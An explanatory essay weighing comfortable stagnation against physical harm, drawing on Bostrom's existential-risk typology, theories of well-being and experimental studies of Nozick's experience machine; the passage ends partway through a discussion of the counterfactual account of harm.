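# Comfortable stagnation and physical harm: which is the worse future, and which can be undone

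## What exactly is being compared?

Comfortable stagnation is a lasting state in which people are safe and content but strive for little, and their society stops developing. Physical harm is injury, illness or death, ranging from one person's broken leg to human extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, but people disagree about whether comfortable stagnation is bad and, if so, how bad. One could see it as a mild disappointment, a future with less in it than there might have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), classes a permanent halt in humanity's development as an existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

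A society can often become safer by giving up risky projects, or progress faster by tolerating accidents. Anyone weighing that trade-off for a whole civilisation over centuries needs some idea of what it would mean to reach the safe extreme and stay there. That is hard to think about when "stagnation" covers several conditions that need not occur together.

### What "stagnation" runs together

Passivity means that other people or machines act for you. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare retells the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of the Blob, who spends every day in front of the television, drinking beer and watching sitcoms, and starts none of the things that happen nearby.

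Pleasure without achievement is different, because it can be strenuous. The handout also lists the idle rich, who move from one amusement to the next. They may plan, travel and compete a good deal without achieving anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you the experience of, say, writing a great novel. Someone on the machine might be ambitious all her life and still achieve nothing, since the novel doesn't exist.

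People can also lose the wish for anything more. The same encyclopedia entry describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He is now free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of what cooking or gardening would be like. He may work hard from dawn to dusk and excel at what he does, so he is neither passive nor idle, but he lacks a want that he might have had. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get, though the monk's want never formed. In a long stagnation, the first generation gives up ambitions it once had, while its grandchildren, like the monk, never form them.

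Comfortable stagnation in the full sense has all of these features, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a passive person who is very bored will complain and may do something about it, but a passive person who wants nothing else won't do either.

### Persons and societies

A society can stagnate even when the people in it do not. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper about predicting technology over the long term, uses "stagnation" for a world in which bottlenecks outpace innovations, so that each new problem is harder to get past than the last. People in such a world might still be working very hard. Technology can also advance quickly while almost everyone does little, if a few people or machines do all the inventing.

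Bostrom, too, uses "stagnation" to describe societies. He defines permanent stagnation as humanity surviving but never reaching technological maturity, the point at which it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is physically feasible. His criteria are purely descriptive, so a future counts as stagnant whether life in it is wretched or delightful.

It is then unclear what it could mean for stagnation to be bad "for society". Philosophers have discussed whether a group can have well-being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they usually discuss the well-being of individuals. If only individuals have well-being, the badness of a stagnant society must lie in the lives of its members, in the better or more numerous lives that never come about, or in something valuable that is not anyone's well-being, such as the growth of knowledge for its own sake.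 Welfarists, who hold that well-being is the only value, must reject the last option.

### Physical harm by size

Physical harm is mostly simpler than stagnation. An injury makes a person's life worse without ending it. An early death takes away the years the person would otherwise have had. Mass death repeats that loss many times and may wreck the institutions the survivors depend on. Extinction kills everyone and prevents all later generations.

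These harms do not always rank in that order for the person who suffers them. Someone who is in the most terrible agony, and will remain in it, has a life that is worse for them than no life at all, so some injuries are worse than death. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that his scale of severity could be extended past death to a "hellish" level, but he does not pursue the idea.

### Bostrom's grid

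The scale belongs to a grid Bostrom built for sorting risks. He describes how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people it affects), its severity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. The grid shows scope and severity.

Scope has five levels. A personal risk affects one person, a local risk a region or a distinct group, and a global risk all or much of the human population. A trans-generational risk affects numerous generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all, or almost all, future generations. Severity has three levels. Imperceptible means barely noticeable. Endurable means that the event causes significant harm without completely ruining people's quality of life. Crushing means that it causes death, or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life. Bostrom fills the cells with examples:

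| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
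| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

For any given probability, risks become more serious towards the top right.

Physical harms fit this well enough. A fatal crash, a genocide and an extinction are all in the crushing column and differ in scope. Comfortable stagnation has a clear scope as well. One person's idle years are personal, a plateau of some centuries is trans-generational, and an endless one is pan-generational. Its severity is harder to classify, because a "reduction of quality of life" needs a starting point and there are two possible ones. If a world stays for good at the standard of a comfortable household today, quality of life has not fallen from what people had before, and the plateau hardly counts even as imperceptible. But the loss may be enormous compared with the lives their descendants could have had, and because it is permanent, it would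 then belong in the crushing column.

Bostrom compares outcomes with what could have been. He argues that an existential catastrophe is so bad more because of the future it destroys than because of any sudden drop in population or average quality of life. He writes that permanent stagnation, like extinction, is both pan-generational and crushing. This position is consistent, but it has the odd result that an outcome can be crushing on the grid and barely noticeable to everyone who lives in it.

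Critics have objected to this from opposite directions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that Bostrom's original definition counts two very different futures as existential risks. In one, a nuclear war soon kills everybody. In the other, humanity lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect that many people would refuse to treat these as morally equivalent. (Bostrom's own claim is a little weaker, that the two are of "comparable seriousness".) *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes nearly the reverse complaint, that Bostrom's 2002 version of the typology set the bar for an existential risk too high because it excluded worldwide suffering that stopped short of extinction. Together, the two complaints raise the worry that the typology can rank a painless but permanent plateau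 as worse than a worldwide horror that eventually ends.

One way to fix the grid is to change its columns. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects that the "terminal" column in an earlier version included outcomes that people survive. Torres would reserve "terminal" for literal endings and place everything else on a spectrum of endurability. A comfortable plateau would then count as endurable even if it never ended. That leaves open where on the spectrum it falls, which could be almost anywhere. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, reject the assumption that most possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, and a pleasant plateau is a natural candidate for a future in between.

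*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes another repair, which is to discuss the outcomes separately. It argues that nearly every ethical view gives us grounds to prevent extinction, whereas the case against a plateau depends heavily on what one thinks future development is for. This seems right, but discussing the outcomes separately gives up on the comparison. It is better to keep both measurements and give a plateau two entries under severity, one for what its people suffer and one for what they miss. They suffer almost nothing, and the real disagreement is about how much they miss.

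### Seven test cases

The choice of examples can easily bias the comparison. Stagnation looks harmless when a lazy summer is compared with a nuclear war, but like the worst thing that could happen when an eternity of stupor is compared with a broken leg. Using seven fixed cases helps prevent this.

1. An idle but pleasant decade. From twenty-five to thirty-five a healthy woman lives on family money, enjoys herself and builds nothing. Then she takes up work and other projects.
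2. A lasting injury. At twenty-five a woman loses the use of her legs in an accident. Her mind and her ambitions are intact.
3. A death at forty. A man who would have lived to eighty dies suddenly and without pain.
4. A comfortable plateau of 300 years that ends. Everyone is safe, healthy and content, few people strive for anything, and the society does not develop. After three centuries it starts to develop again.
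5. A comfortable plateau that never ends. Life is the same as in the 300-year plateau, and no generation ever leaves it.
6. A disaster that kills most people but is followed by recovery. The survivors' descendants rebuild what was lost and go on from there.
7. Extinction. Everyone dies, and nobody comes after them.

The two plateaus differ only in how long they last, so if we judge them differently, duration must be the reason. The disaster and extinction differ in whether anyone is left to rebuild. The idle decade and the injury each happen to one young woman. In the idle decade she has an able body and does little with it, while in the injury case she has plans and a body that makes some of them harder.

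How bad any of these is for the people in it depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being and distinguish it from moral goodness. Giving money to charity may be admirable whether or not it does the giver any good, and someone could think the idle decade shameful without thinking it was bad for the woman who enjoyed it.

There are three main theories:

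- Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. For a hedonist the idle decade may be among the best years of the woman's life.
- Desire theory is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. Here everything turns on whether she wanted something else.
- Objective-list theory is the theory that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Those who hold it can say that the decade cost her something even if she never missed it. Perfectionism, the theory that a good life develops and exercises human capacities, is one account of what belongs on the list and why.

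### Who recovers?

A recoverable outcome is a bad state from which those in it, or their successors, still have a realistic chance of reaching a good one. An irrecoverable outcome is a bad state that will almost certainly last, because people cannot leave it or never will. Because the first definition includes successors, an outcome can count as recoverable even if those who were in the bad state never reach the good one themselves.

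The society in the 300-year plateau recovers by stipulation. If, for simplicity, everyone lives to eighty and the number of births is the same every year, then the people alive during any part of the plateau were born over a span of 380 years, starting 80 years before it. Those born in the first 220 years of the plateau die before it ends, so about 58 per cent of these people spend their entire lives inside it. If a life of comfortable stagnation is bad for the person who lives it, then for most of them the society's later recovery never makes up for that harm.

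The same holds for physical harm, where it is more familiar. Bostrom prints a graph of world population over the last century on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely register, because the population recovered. The disaster in the sixth test case is likewise recoverable for humanity, but not for the billions of people it killed. Torres illustrates this distinction with ageing, which kills every member of the human lineage but not the lineage itself.

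Recovery is not all or nothing for a single person either. The woman who idled from twenty-five to thirty-five has recovered by forty in the sense that her life is going well again, but the lost decade may still count against her life as a whole. Philosophers disagree about a related question, whether a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, when both contain the same total well-being. Those who think the improving life is better might say that her later years partly redeem the lost decade, while those who count only the total will say that the later years don't change what the decade was worth.

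A person can also recover when her society does not. In the permanent plateau, someone may grow restless at fifty, teach herself the violin and become very good at it. On most accounts of well-being, her life goes better for it, even though her society remains stagnant.

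## Is a pleasant, passive life bad for the person who lives it?

An idle decade can harm a person later, by leaving her without skills she could have learned or with a habit of giving up early. These harms are instrumental, meaning that the decade is bad because of what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of an instrumental good, valuable only as a means. Every theory of well-being can count instrumental harms, so they don't help us choose between the theories. If a woman comes out of an idle decade with her health, friendships and abilities intact, was the decade itself bad for her?

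### Hedonism and Mill's higher pleasures

A hedonist would judge a woman's idle decade by comparing it with what she would have done otherwise. If she would have trained as a surgeon and enjoyed that less than swimming and long lunches, the idle decade was better for her. If she would have enjoyed surgery more, the decade was worse for her, but only by the difference in pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave hedonism its simplest form, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so by his measures it makes no difference whether the pleasure came from saving a patient or from a good lunch.

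There are good reasons to hold this view. The case for it, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit me except insofar as I enjoy it. The woman has no complaint about her decade. If an onlooker calls it a waste, a hedonist can ask who it was bad for, and may suspect that the onlooker simply disapproves of her.

Judging a life only by the duration and intensity of its pleasures is harder to accept when the pleasures are very simple and very numerous. The same encyclopedia entry describes a soul waiting to be born, who must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one. The human life totals 80,000 units, so by this measure an oyster that lives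 for 80,001 years has the better life. Some people accept this, but many others say they would refuse the oyster's life at any length.

John Stuart Mill tried to defend hedonism against the oyster objection by adding a third property, quality. He claimed that some pleasures are by their nature more valuable than others. On his view, the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure. His evidence was the choices of "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds. A follower of Mill can therefore say that the woman lost something if she filled her decade with drinking and sunbathing, even if she enjoyed every minute.

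Mill's ranking of pleasures by quality gives only limited support to the complaint about idleness, which concerns effort and results. Someone who reads Shakespeare on a sofa for ten years is passive and achieves nothing, yet she enjoys one of Mill's higher pleasures throughout. Mill's test would also fail in a long period of stagnation, because it relies on judges who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If nobody has made a hard-won discovery for ten generations, nobody alive can report how good it feels.

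Another old objection is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist. Full hedonism claims both that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain and that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. Mill can keep the first claim, but he gives up the second if Shakespeare's pleasures are better for some reason other than how pleasant they are, such as their nobility, which Mill mentions. He could reply that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant and that only pleasantness adds value. That is coherent, but it is hard to see how nobility could have this effect. Someone who thinks nobility matters might as well call it good in itself, which would make her an objective-list theorist.

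Hedonists who dislike monotony can also hold that a pleasure exactly like a thousand earlier ones adds little or nothing to a life. That would lower their rating of the life of the Blob, Susan Wolf's man in front of the television, but not of the life of an idle rich person who varies her amusements.

### Nozick's machine

For decades, most philosophers thought that Robert Nozick's experience machine refuted hedonism outright. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, sets up the case like this:

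1. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you want, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head.
2. You pick your experiences for the next two years from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years' worth.
3. While you are in the tank, you think it is all really happening.
4. Other people can plug in as well, so nobody needs you to stay outside.
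5. Would you plug in for life?

Robert Nozick imagines a machine that would give us any experiences we wanted while our bodies floated in a tank. He thinks we would not plug in, though we should if experiences were all that mattered, and he gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, as well as have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would confine us to a human-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

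Nozick then imagines other machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns you into whatever person you would like to be. Surely, he says, nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides our experiences and our characters. A result machine produces in the world any result you would have produced. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us.

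Of these machines, the result machine is the closest to comfortable stagnation. The idle woman isn't deceived. Her beaches and her friends are real, and she may well be witty and kind. If she lives in a society where machines do all the work, the harvest comes in and the sick recover without her help, much as if she had a result machine. Of Nozick's three reasons, only the first, that we want to do things, clearly applies to her. So people's refusal to enter the tank counts against idleness only if they refuse for that reason, rather than because they hate deception or would miss their families.

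Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989. In this version you enter for the rest of your life, and he asks whether that life would be the best one, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He allows that a limited spell in the machine might be quite acceptable, and might teach you something useful for your actual life afterwards. An idle decade is also limited, so his argument doesn't count against it. He is harsher about a whole life of "bovine contentment", which he calls happy but superficial. To support that judgment, he relies on Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and on his readers' agreement.

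Whether the machine refutes hedonism depends on how one gets from a refusal to a claim about value. In slides for a 2018 talk, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they think may be the best version of the argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. As far as experiences go, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people still prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
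3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them in itself.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for people in itself.
6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

Nozick supported the second and third steps from his armchair. Other philosophers have since tested them.

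### What people choose

Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Sixty-six, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. That supports the second step, but the students' reasons cast doubt on the third. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Another 9 per cent thought coming out every two years would be depressing, and a hedonist could refuse for the same reason.

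In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the question round. In De Brigard's vignette, you learn that you have been in an experience machine all along, because someone connected you by mistake in place of another person. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay, in which case the operators will erase your memory of the conversation. De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, about 24 for each version. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports what they chose:

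- Among students who learned nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose reality.
- Among students who learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent chose reality.
- Among students who learned that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent chose reality.

In a further version, De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. More people should have left if contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, and nearly everyone should have left for Monaco if only pleasure mattered. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. On this account, people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they are used to reality, and refuse to leave De Brigard's because they are used to the machine.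 *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

The data are thin for such a strong conclusion. The 13 per cent is three students out of 24, and De Brigard did not give Nozick's own scenario to any of his groups for comparison. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed case only moves status quo bias to the machine's side rather than removing it. The philosopher Basil Smith questioned in 2011 whether preferring the status quo is a bias at all. Going back to reality would mean losing all one's friends and familiar places, and people can sensibly want to keep those.

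Weijers tried to write a scenario that avoids these problems. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and on society. This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. (Weijers's notes put the group at 77 students, which would make that 42 people. Rowland gives 82, which does not fit the percentage.)

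The gap between this result and the result for Nozick's scenario is about 40 percentage points. In *There's No Place Like Home*, the slides for a later talk, Weijers (2019) attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a half-and-half past. Only the last change isolates status quo bias, so the bias looks real but fairly modest. Weijers concluded that the cleaned-up scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

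*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) reports evidence against the idea that philosophers handle this thought experiment better than students do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality in Löhr's study misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the machine.

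Two other experiments bear more directly on a comfortable life in the real world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. The share who chose pleasure rose from 29 per cent with the machine to 53 per cent with the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill is a different thought experiment, because it changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. That is a fair criticism if the target is hedonism, but it makes the pill a better comparison for the idle decade, because the woman's pleasures also leave her in the real world. About half of the people asked accepted pleasure they had done nothing to earn, so long as it didn't cut them off from the world.

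The other experiment is in Weijers's 2019 slides. He offered 140 American adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a place in a reliable machine that each person enters alone, and 58 per cent refused. He then told a second group of 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and only 32 per cent refused. Much of what looks like attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to particular people, whom the idle woman still has around her.

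The surveys have weakened the argument's third step by pointing to other explanations of why people refuse. They do not establish what is good for anyone, because even if most people cared about wealth for its own sake, it would not follow that wealth is good in itself. The answers also change by tens of percentage points when the story changes, so no single figure deserves much trust.

### Two lives that feel the same

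Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, defends a version of the experience machine argument that does not depend on whether anyone would plug in. Two people, A and B, have lives that feel exactly the same from the inside from beginning to end, but A lives in reality and B lives in a machine. Lin argues that A is better off than B. Hedonism implies that A is not better off, so if Lin is right, hedonism is false. Neither person ever switches, so status quo bias does not affect the comparison. Lin concludes that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

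Rowland tested the same idea with a new version of Boris, whose two possible futures would be equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Participants had no option to say it made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. Rowland answers that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said the two lives were equally good.

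Rowland also uses the equal-happiness version to reinterpret the earlier results. Many people may think that reality is good for us but that pleasure is better. They would put Boris in the machine when it makes him far happier, and take him out when it doesn't. That would explain why more of De Brigard's students left for Monaco than for prison.

Weijers and Nicholls raise an objection they call the freebie problem. Suppose both lives score seven out of ten for experience, but A scores nine out of ten for reality and B scores one. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only experience matters should still choose A's life, because the extra reality doesn't make it worse and might make it better. We would therefore expect nearly everyone to prefer A even if they mostly believed in hedonism. Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate two lives separately, one very happy in a machine and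 the other slightly happy in reality.

This objection seems to work against Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should do. It works less well against Lin, whose premise is about which life is better. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should answer that probably neither life is better, even if she would pick A to be safe. If people still judge that A is better off, the freebie doesn't explain that judgment.

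Hedonists have also tried to explain the judgement away. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the wish to stay in touch with reality ultimately comes from pleasure. Lin replies that the cause of an attitude does not show what is valuable. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that reproduction is the only good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest instead that we are unknowingly making a moral judgement, since a life in reality may give other people a novel or a scientific discovery, while a life in the machine gives them nothing.

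That suggestion matters more for idleness than for the machine. People who look down on the idle woman may be objecting that she contributes nothing, which would be no reason to think her badly off. To set that objection aside, imagine two women who are equally happy for ten years, both in the real world. One of them also builds a boat that nobody else will ever use. If the boatbuilder's decade was better *for her*, hedonism has left something out. I suspect most people would say it was better. Even if they wouldn't, the comparison shows that hedonists and their critics disagree about whether building a boat that makes nobody happier can still be good for the builder.

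### Wanting less

Desire theorists would judge the idle woman's decade by whether she got what she wanted. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Derek Parfit's formulation as part of the standard classification. It says that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. Because the theory considers her whole life, the decade may count as worse for her if she longed at twenty to be a surgeon, or regrets at forty that she never was. If she only ever wanted leisure and company, then on this view the decade went about as well as it could.

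According to desire theories, the experience machine would be bad for most people because they want to live in reality and the machine would frustrate that desire. But some people want to plug in, and these theories imply that they would be better off inside, which is awkward for anyone who shares Nozick's reaction against the machine. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the common view that the machine is no problem for desire theories. Nozick wrote in 1989 that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, so his own case did not rest on desire.

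A larger difficulty is that people can get what they want by wanting less. Suppose a man has ten equally strong wants and six are fulfilled. If well-being is the share of wants fulfilled, he can go from 60 per cent to 100 by giving up the other four. If each frustrated want cancels a fulfilled one, giving them up takes him from two to six. Either way, nothing else in his life has improved. If only fulfilled wants count, he stays at six, but he can raise his score by acquiring new wants that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined someone who gives you an addictive drug and a lifetime's free supply of it. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for the drug and fulfil it. Few people would think this improves their lives. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction.

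In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster studied how people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation when it happens without the person's awareness, to ease the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience that the grapes really are sour. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available.

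By that standard, the idle woman's preference looks healthy, because she isn't making the best of a bad situation. She has money, health and time, and could start medical school next autumn.

Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting poverty learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measures of their pleasure or desires hide how badly off they are. He cited a health survey in India after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widows reported poor health far less often than widowers did, though there was no reason to think the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) described Indian women who had accepted low wages, or a husband's violence, as a woman's lot. She argued that governments should therefore secure central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, for everyone, whatever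 people say they want.

Sen and Nussbaum's argument is harder to apply to a comfortable plateau, whose people are content because they have forgotten what else there is. Sen and Nussbaum can point to hunger, illness and violence, which are bad on almost any view and so give us an independent reason to distrust the contentment of people who suffer them. The people of the plateau are well fed, healthy and safe. They lack only striving, and whether striving is good for people is the question in dispute. Anyone who criticises their contentment as adaptive has already assumed that they are missing something worth having. Nussbaum also asks whether people have real opportunities, not whether they use them, which is why she treats a person who fasts quite differently from one who starves. If universities and workshops are open but nobody goes in, the plateau may still satisfy her list.

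Desire theorists usually respond by counting only some desires. Some count the desires a person would have if she were well informed and could vividly imagine the alternatives. Others count the desires she formed autonomously, without manipulation and with other options available. The idle woman probably passes both tests. The sheltered monk, who has no conception of being a cook, fails the first test, and so may people born two centuries into a plateau.

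The repair has limits, because full information need not make anyone ambitious. A person who knew exactly what composing a symphony is like, including the bad nights, might reasonably stay on the beach. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares, and accepted that counting grass is good for this man.

Autonomy raises a different problem because hardly anyone chooses her first ambitions. A child of two surgeons who grows up among prize-winners has her desires shaped by her surroundings, just as a child raised in comfortable stagnation does. A strict test of autonomy, applied evenly, would discount both children's desires. If we count the ambitious child's desires because ambition is good for her, then desire no longer settles whether a life is good for the person living it.

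### What makes achievement valuable

On an objective-list theory, the boatbuilder has an achievement that the other woman lacks, whether or not either of them cares. This matches what many people think about the two decades, but it raises the question of why achievement belongs on the list, which perfectionists try to answer.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka counts the capacity to form and carry out plans among the properties central to human nature. A goal exercises that capacity more if it extends further through time, involves more people or things, and organises many smaller goals beneath it. Founding a hospital exercises it far more than tying a shoelace. The idle woman still exercises it during her decade when she plans journeys and dinners, but her plans are short and few of them build on one another.

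Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that ends in a product, which the person brings about competently and not by luck. She explains difficulty in terms of effort. Achievement is valuable, she argues, because it exercises the will and the capacity for reason, which she takes to be characteristic human capacities. The product itself can be worthless. Climbing a mountain, for example, may be a great achievement even if being at the summit is of no use to anyone.

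This has two consequences for comfortable lives. First, "pleasure without achievement" describes fewer people than one might think. A rich idler who trains for two years and crosses an ocean in a small boat has achieved a good deal, and the same may be true of people who play difficult games. Second, people can still achieve things when machines do all the necessary work. If a product need not be useful, it doesn't matter that a machine could have made a better one. A perfectionist should therefore regret that people on a comfortable plateau have stopped trying, since they would still have plenty to try.

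It also has an odd consequence, because if difficulty creates value, we can make life better by making it harder. A man who straps weights to his ankles before walking to work makes the walk something of an achievement. A perfectionist can reply that people have limited energy, and that the weights use up energy better put into a long, intelligent project, which exercises reason as well as will. That reply seems sufficient for someone with other things to do, but it is less convincing in a world where nothing needs doing. There, a perfectionist may have to recommend the ankle weights or something like them.

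Neither account specifies how large the loss is. The idle decade still contains pleasure, friendship and perhaps some knowledge, all of which appear on most objective lists. An objective-list theorist could consistently think that ten missing years of achievement outweigh ten years of fun, or that they make a good life only slightly worse. To judge the decade bad overall, the theorist also needs a view about how much achievement is worth compared with everything else on the list.

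### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose that the woman tried law and painting, understood what each had to offer, and was indifferent to both. An objective-list theorist must still say that her lack of achievement was bad for her. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Otherwise, our conception of her good would be alien to her.

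The objection is strong against anyone who would push her into law school for her own good. Three years of boredom for a law degree would do her little good, and most objective-list theorists would not want to deny that. Parfit suggested a compromise in which the good life consists of worthwhile activities that the person also wants and enjoys. On this view, neither achievement without interest nor enjoyment of something worthless does a person much good.

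On this hybrid view, the idle woman missed a life in which she came to care about something difficult and succeeded at it. That life could have been better for her even if it doesn't attract her now, just as a child who has never heard music could benefit from a violin without wanting one. This answers a good part of Railton's objection, because the good would not have been alien to her in that life. Railton's qualification, "rational and aware", also supports this answer, since the woman might have cared if she had known more.

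If we compare her with a person who has different wants, we need a way to say which new wants would be an improvement. Parfit's example of the addict shows that not just any will do. The hybrid theorist says that the new wants must be for worthwhile things. A hedonist or a simple desire theorist will answer that this assumes what it was meant to prove, which brings the dispute back to the example of the boat.

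The hybrid view nonetheless seems to fit the cases best. It explains why an achievement someone hates does not make her life go well, and why a contented life can still have missed a great deal. It also implies that the idle decade is a mild loss, because it contained real friendships and pleasures and ended while she still had time to care about other things. A whole life without any such interest is a larger loss, even though the person does not notice it.

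Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* observes that the main theories of well-being give fairly similar advice today, because health, money and education make people better off on any of them. Their advice would differ more in a very advanced society that could design its own members. Such a society might fill itself with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could consider this an excellent use of resources, but on an objective-list theory it might lack almost everything of value. The theories divide in a similar way over humans living on a comfortable plateau, though that case is much milder. The table assumes a person who is content and suffers no harm later on.

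| Theory | Passivity | Pleasure without achievement | Lost motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonism | No loss, unless activity would have been more pleasant | No loss, unless achieving something would have been more pleasant | No loss, and a gain if ambition was frustrating |
| Hedonism with Mill's higher pleasures | A loss only if it shuts out the higher pleasures | No loss if the pleasures are of the higher kind | A loss if the person stops seeking higher pleasures |
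| Desire theory, counting actual wants | No loss for someone who wants to be passive | No loss, unless the person wanted to achieve something | Little or no loss once the want has gone |
| Desire theory, counting informed or autonomous wants | Depends on what the person would want if she knew the alternatives | Depends on whether she would then want to achieve something | A loss if knowledge or real choice would bring the want back |
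| Objective-list theory | A loss of the goods that require activity | A loss, of uncertain size | A loss, because the person stops pursuing goods on the list |
| Perfectionism | A serious loss, because will and reason go unused | A loss, but a smaller one if the amusements are difficult | A serious loss if the capacities wither |
| Hybrid of enjoyment and worthwhile activity | A loss, except where passive enjoyment has a worthwhile object | A partial loss, since friendship and knowledge may remain | A loss compared with a life in which the person had come to care |

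## Can lost purpose be as bad for someone as injury or death?

A contented person who stops caring about anything difficult has lost something, according to both objective-list theories and the hybrid theory that combines enjoyment with worthwhile activity. Neither theory determines how large the loss is. One way to estimate it is to compare it with harms that people understand better, such as a lasting injury or a death at forty, and work out how bad idleness would have to be to match them. This comparison requires an account of harm broad enough to cover all of them.

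### Worse off than what?

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. A crash that breaks a cyclist's leg harms her because she would otherwise have been uninjured. Stagnation can involve harm in the same way. Suppose a novelist inherits a fortune at forty, stops writing and never takes up anything else. If her life would have gone better had she kept writing, the inheritance harmed her, however much she enjoyed it.

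On this account, some odd things count as harms. If your aunt means to leave you her house but leaves it to a charity instead, you are worse off than you would have been, but few people would say she harmed you. Whether something counts as a harm also depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. If the novelist was about to lose interest in writing anyway, the inheritance did not make her worse off.

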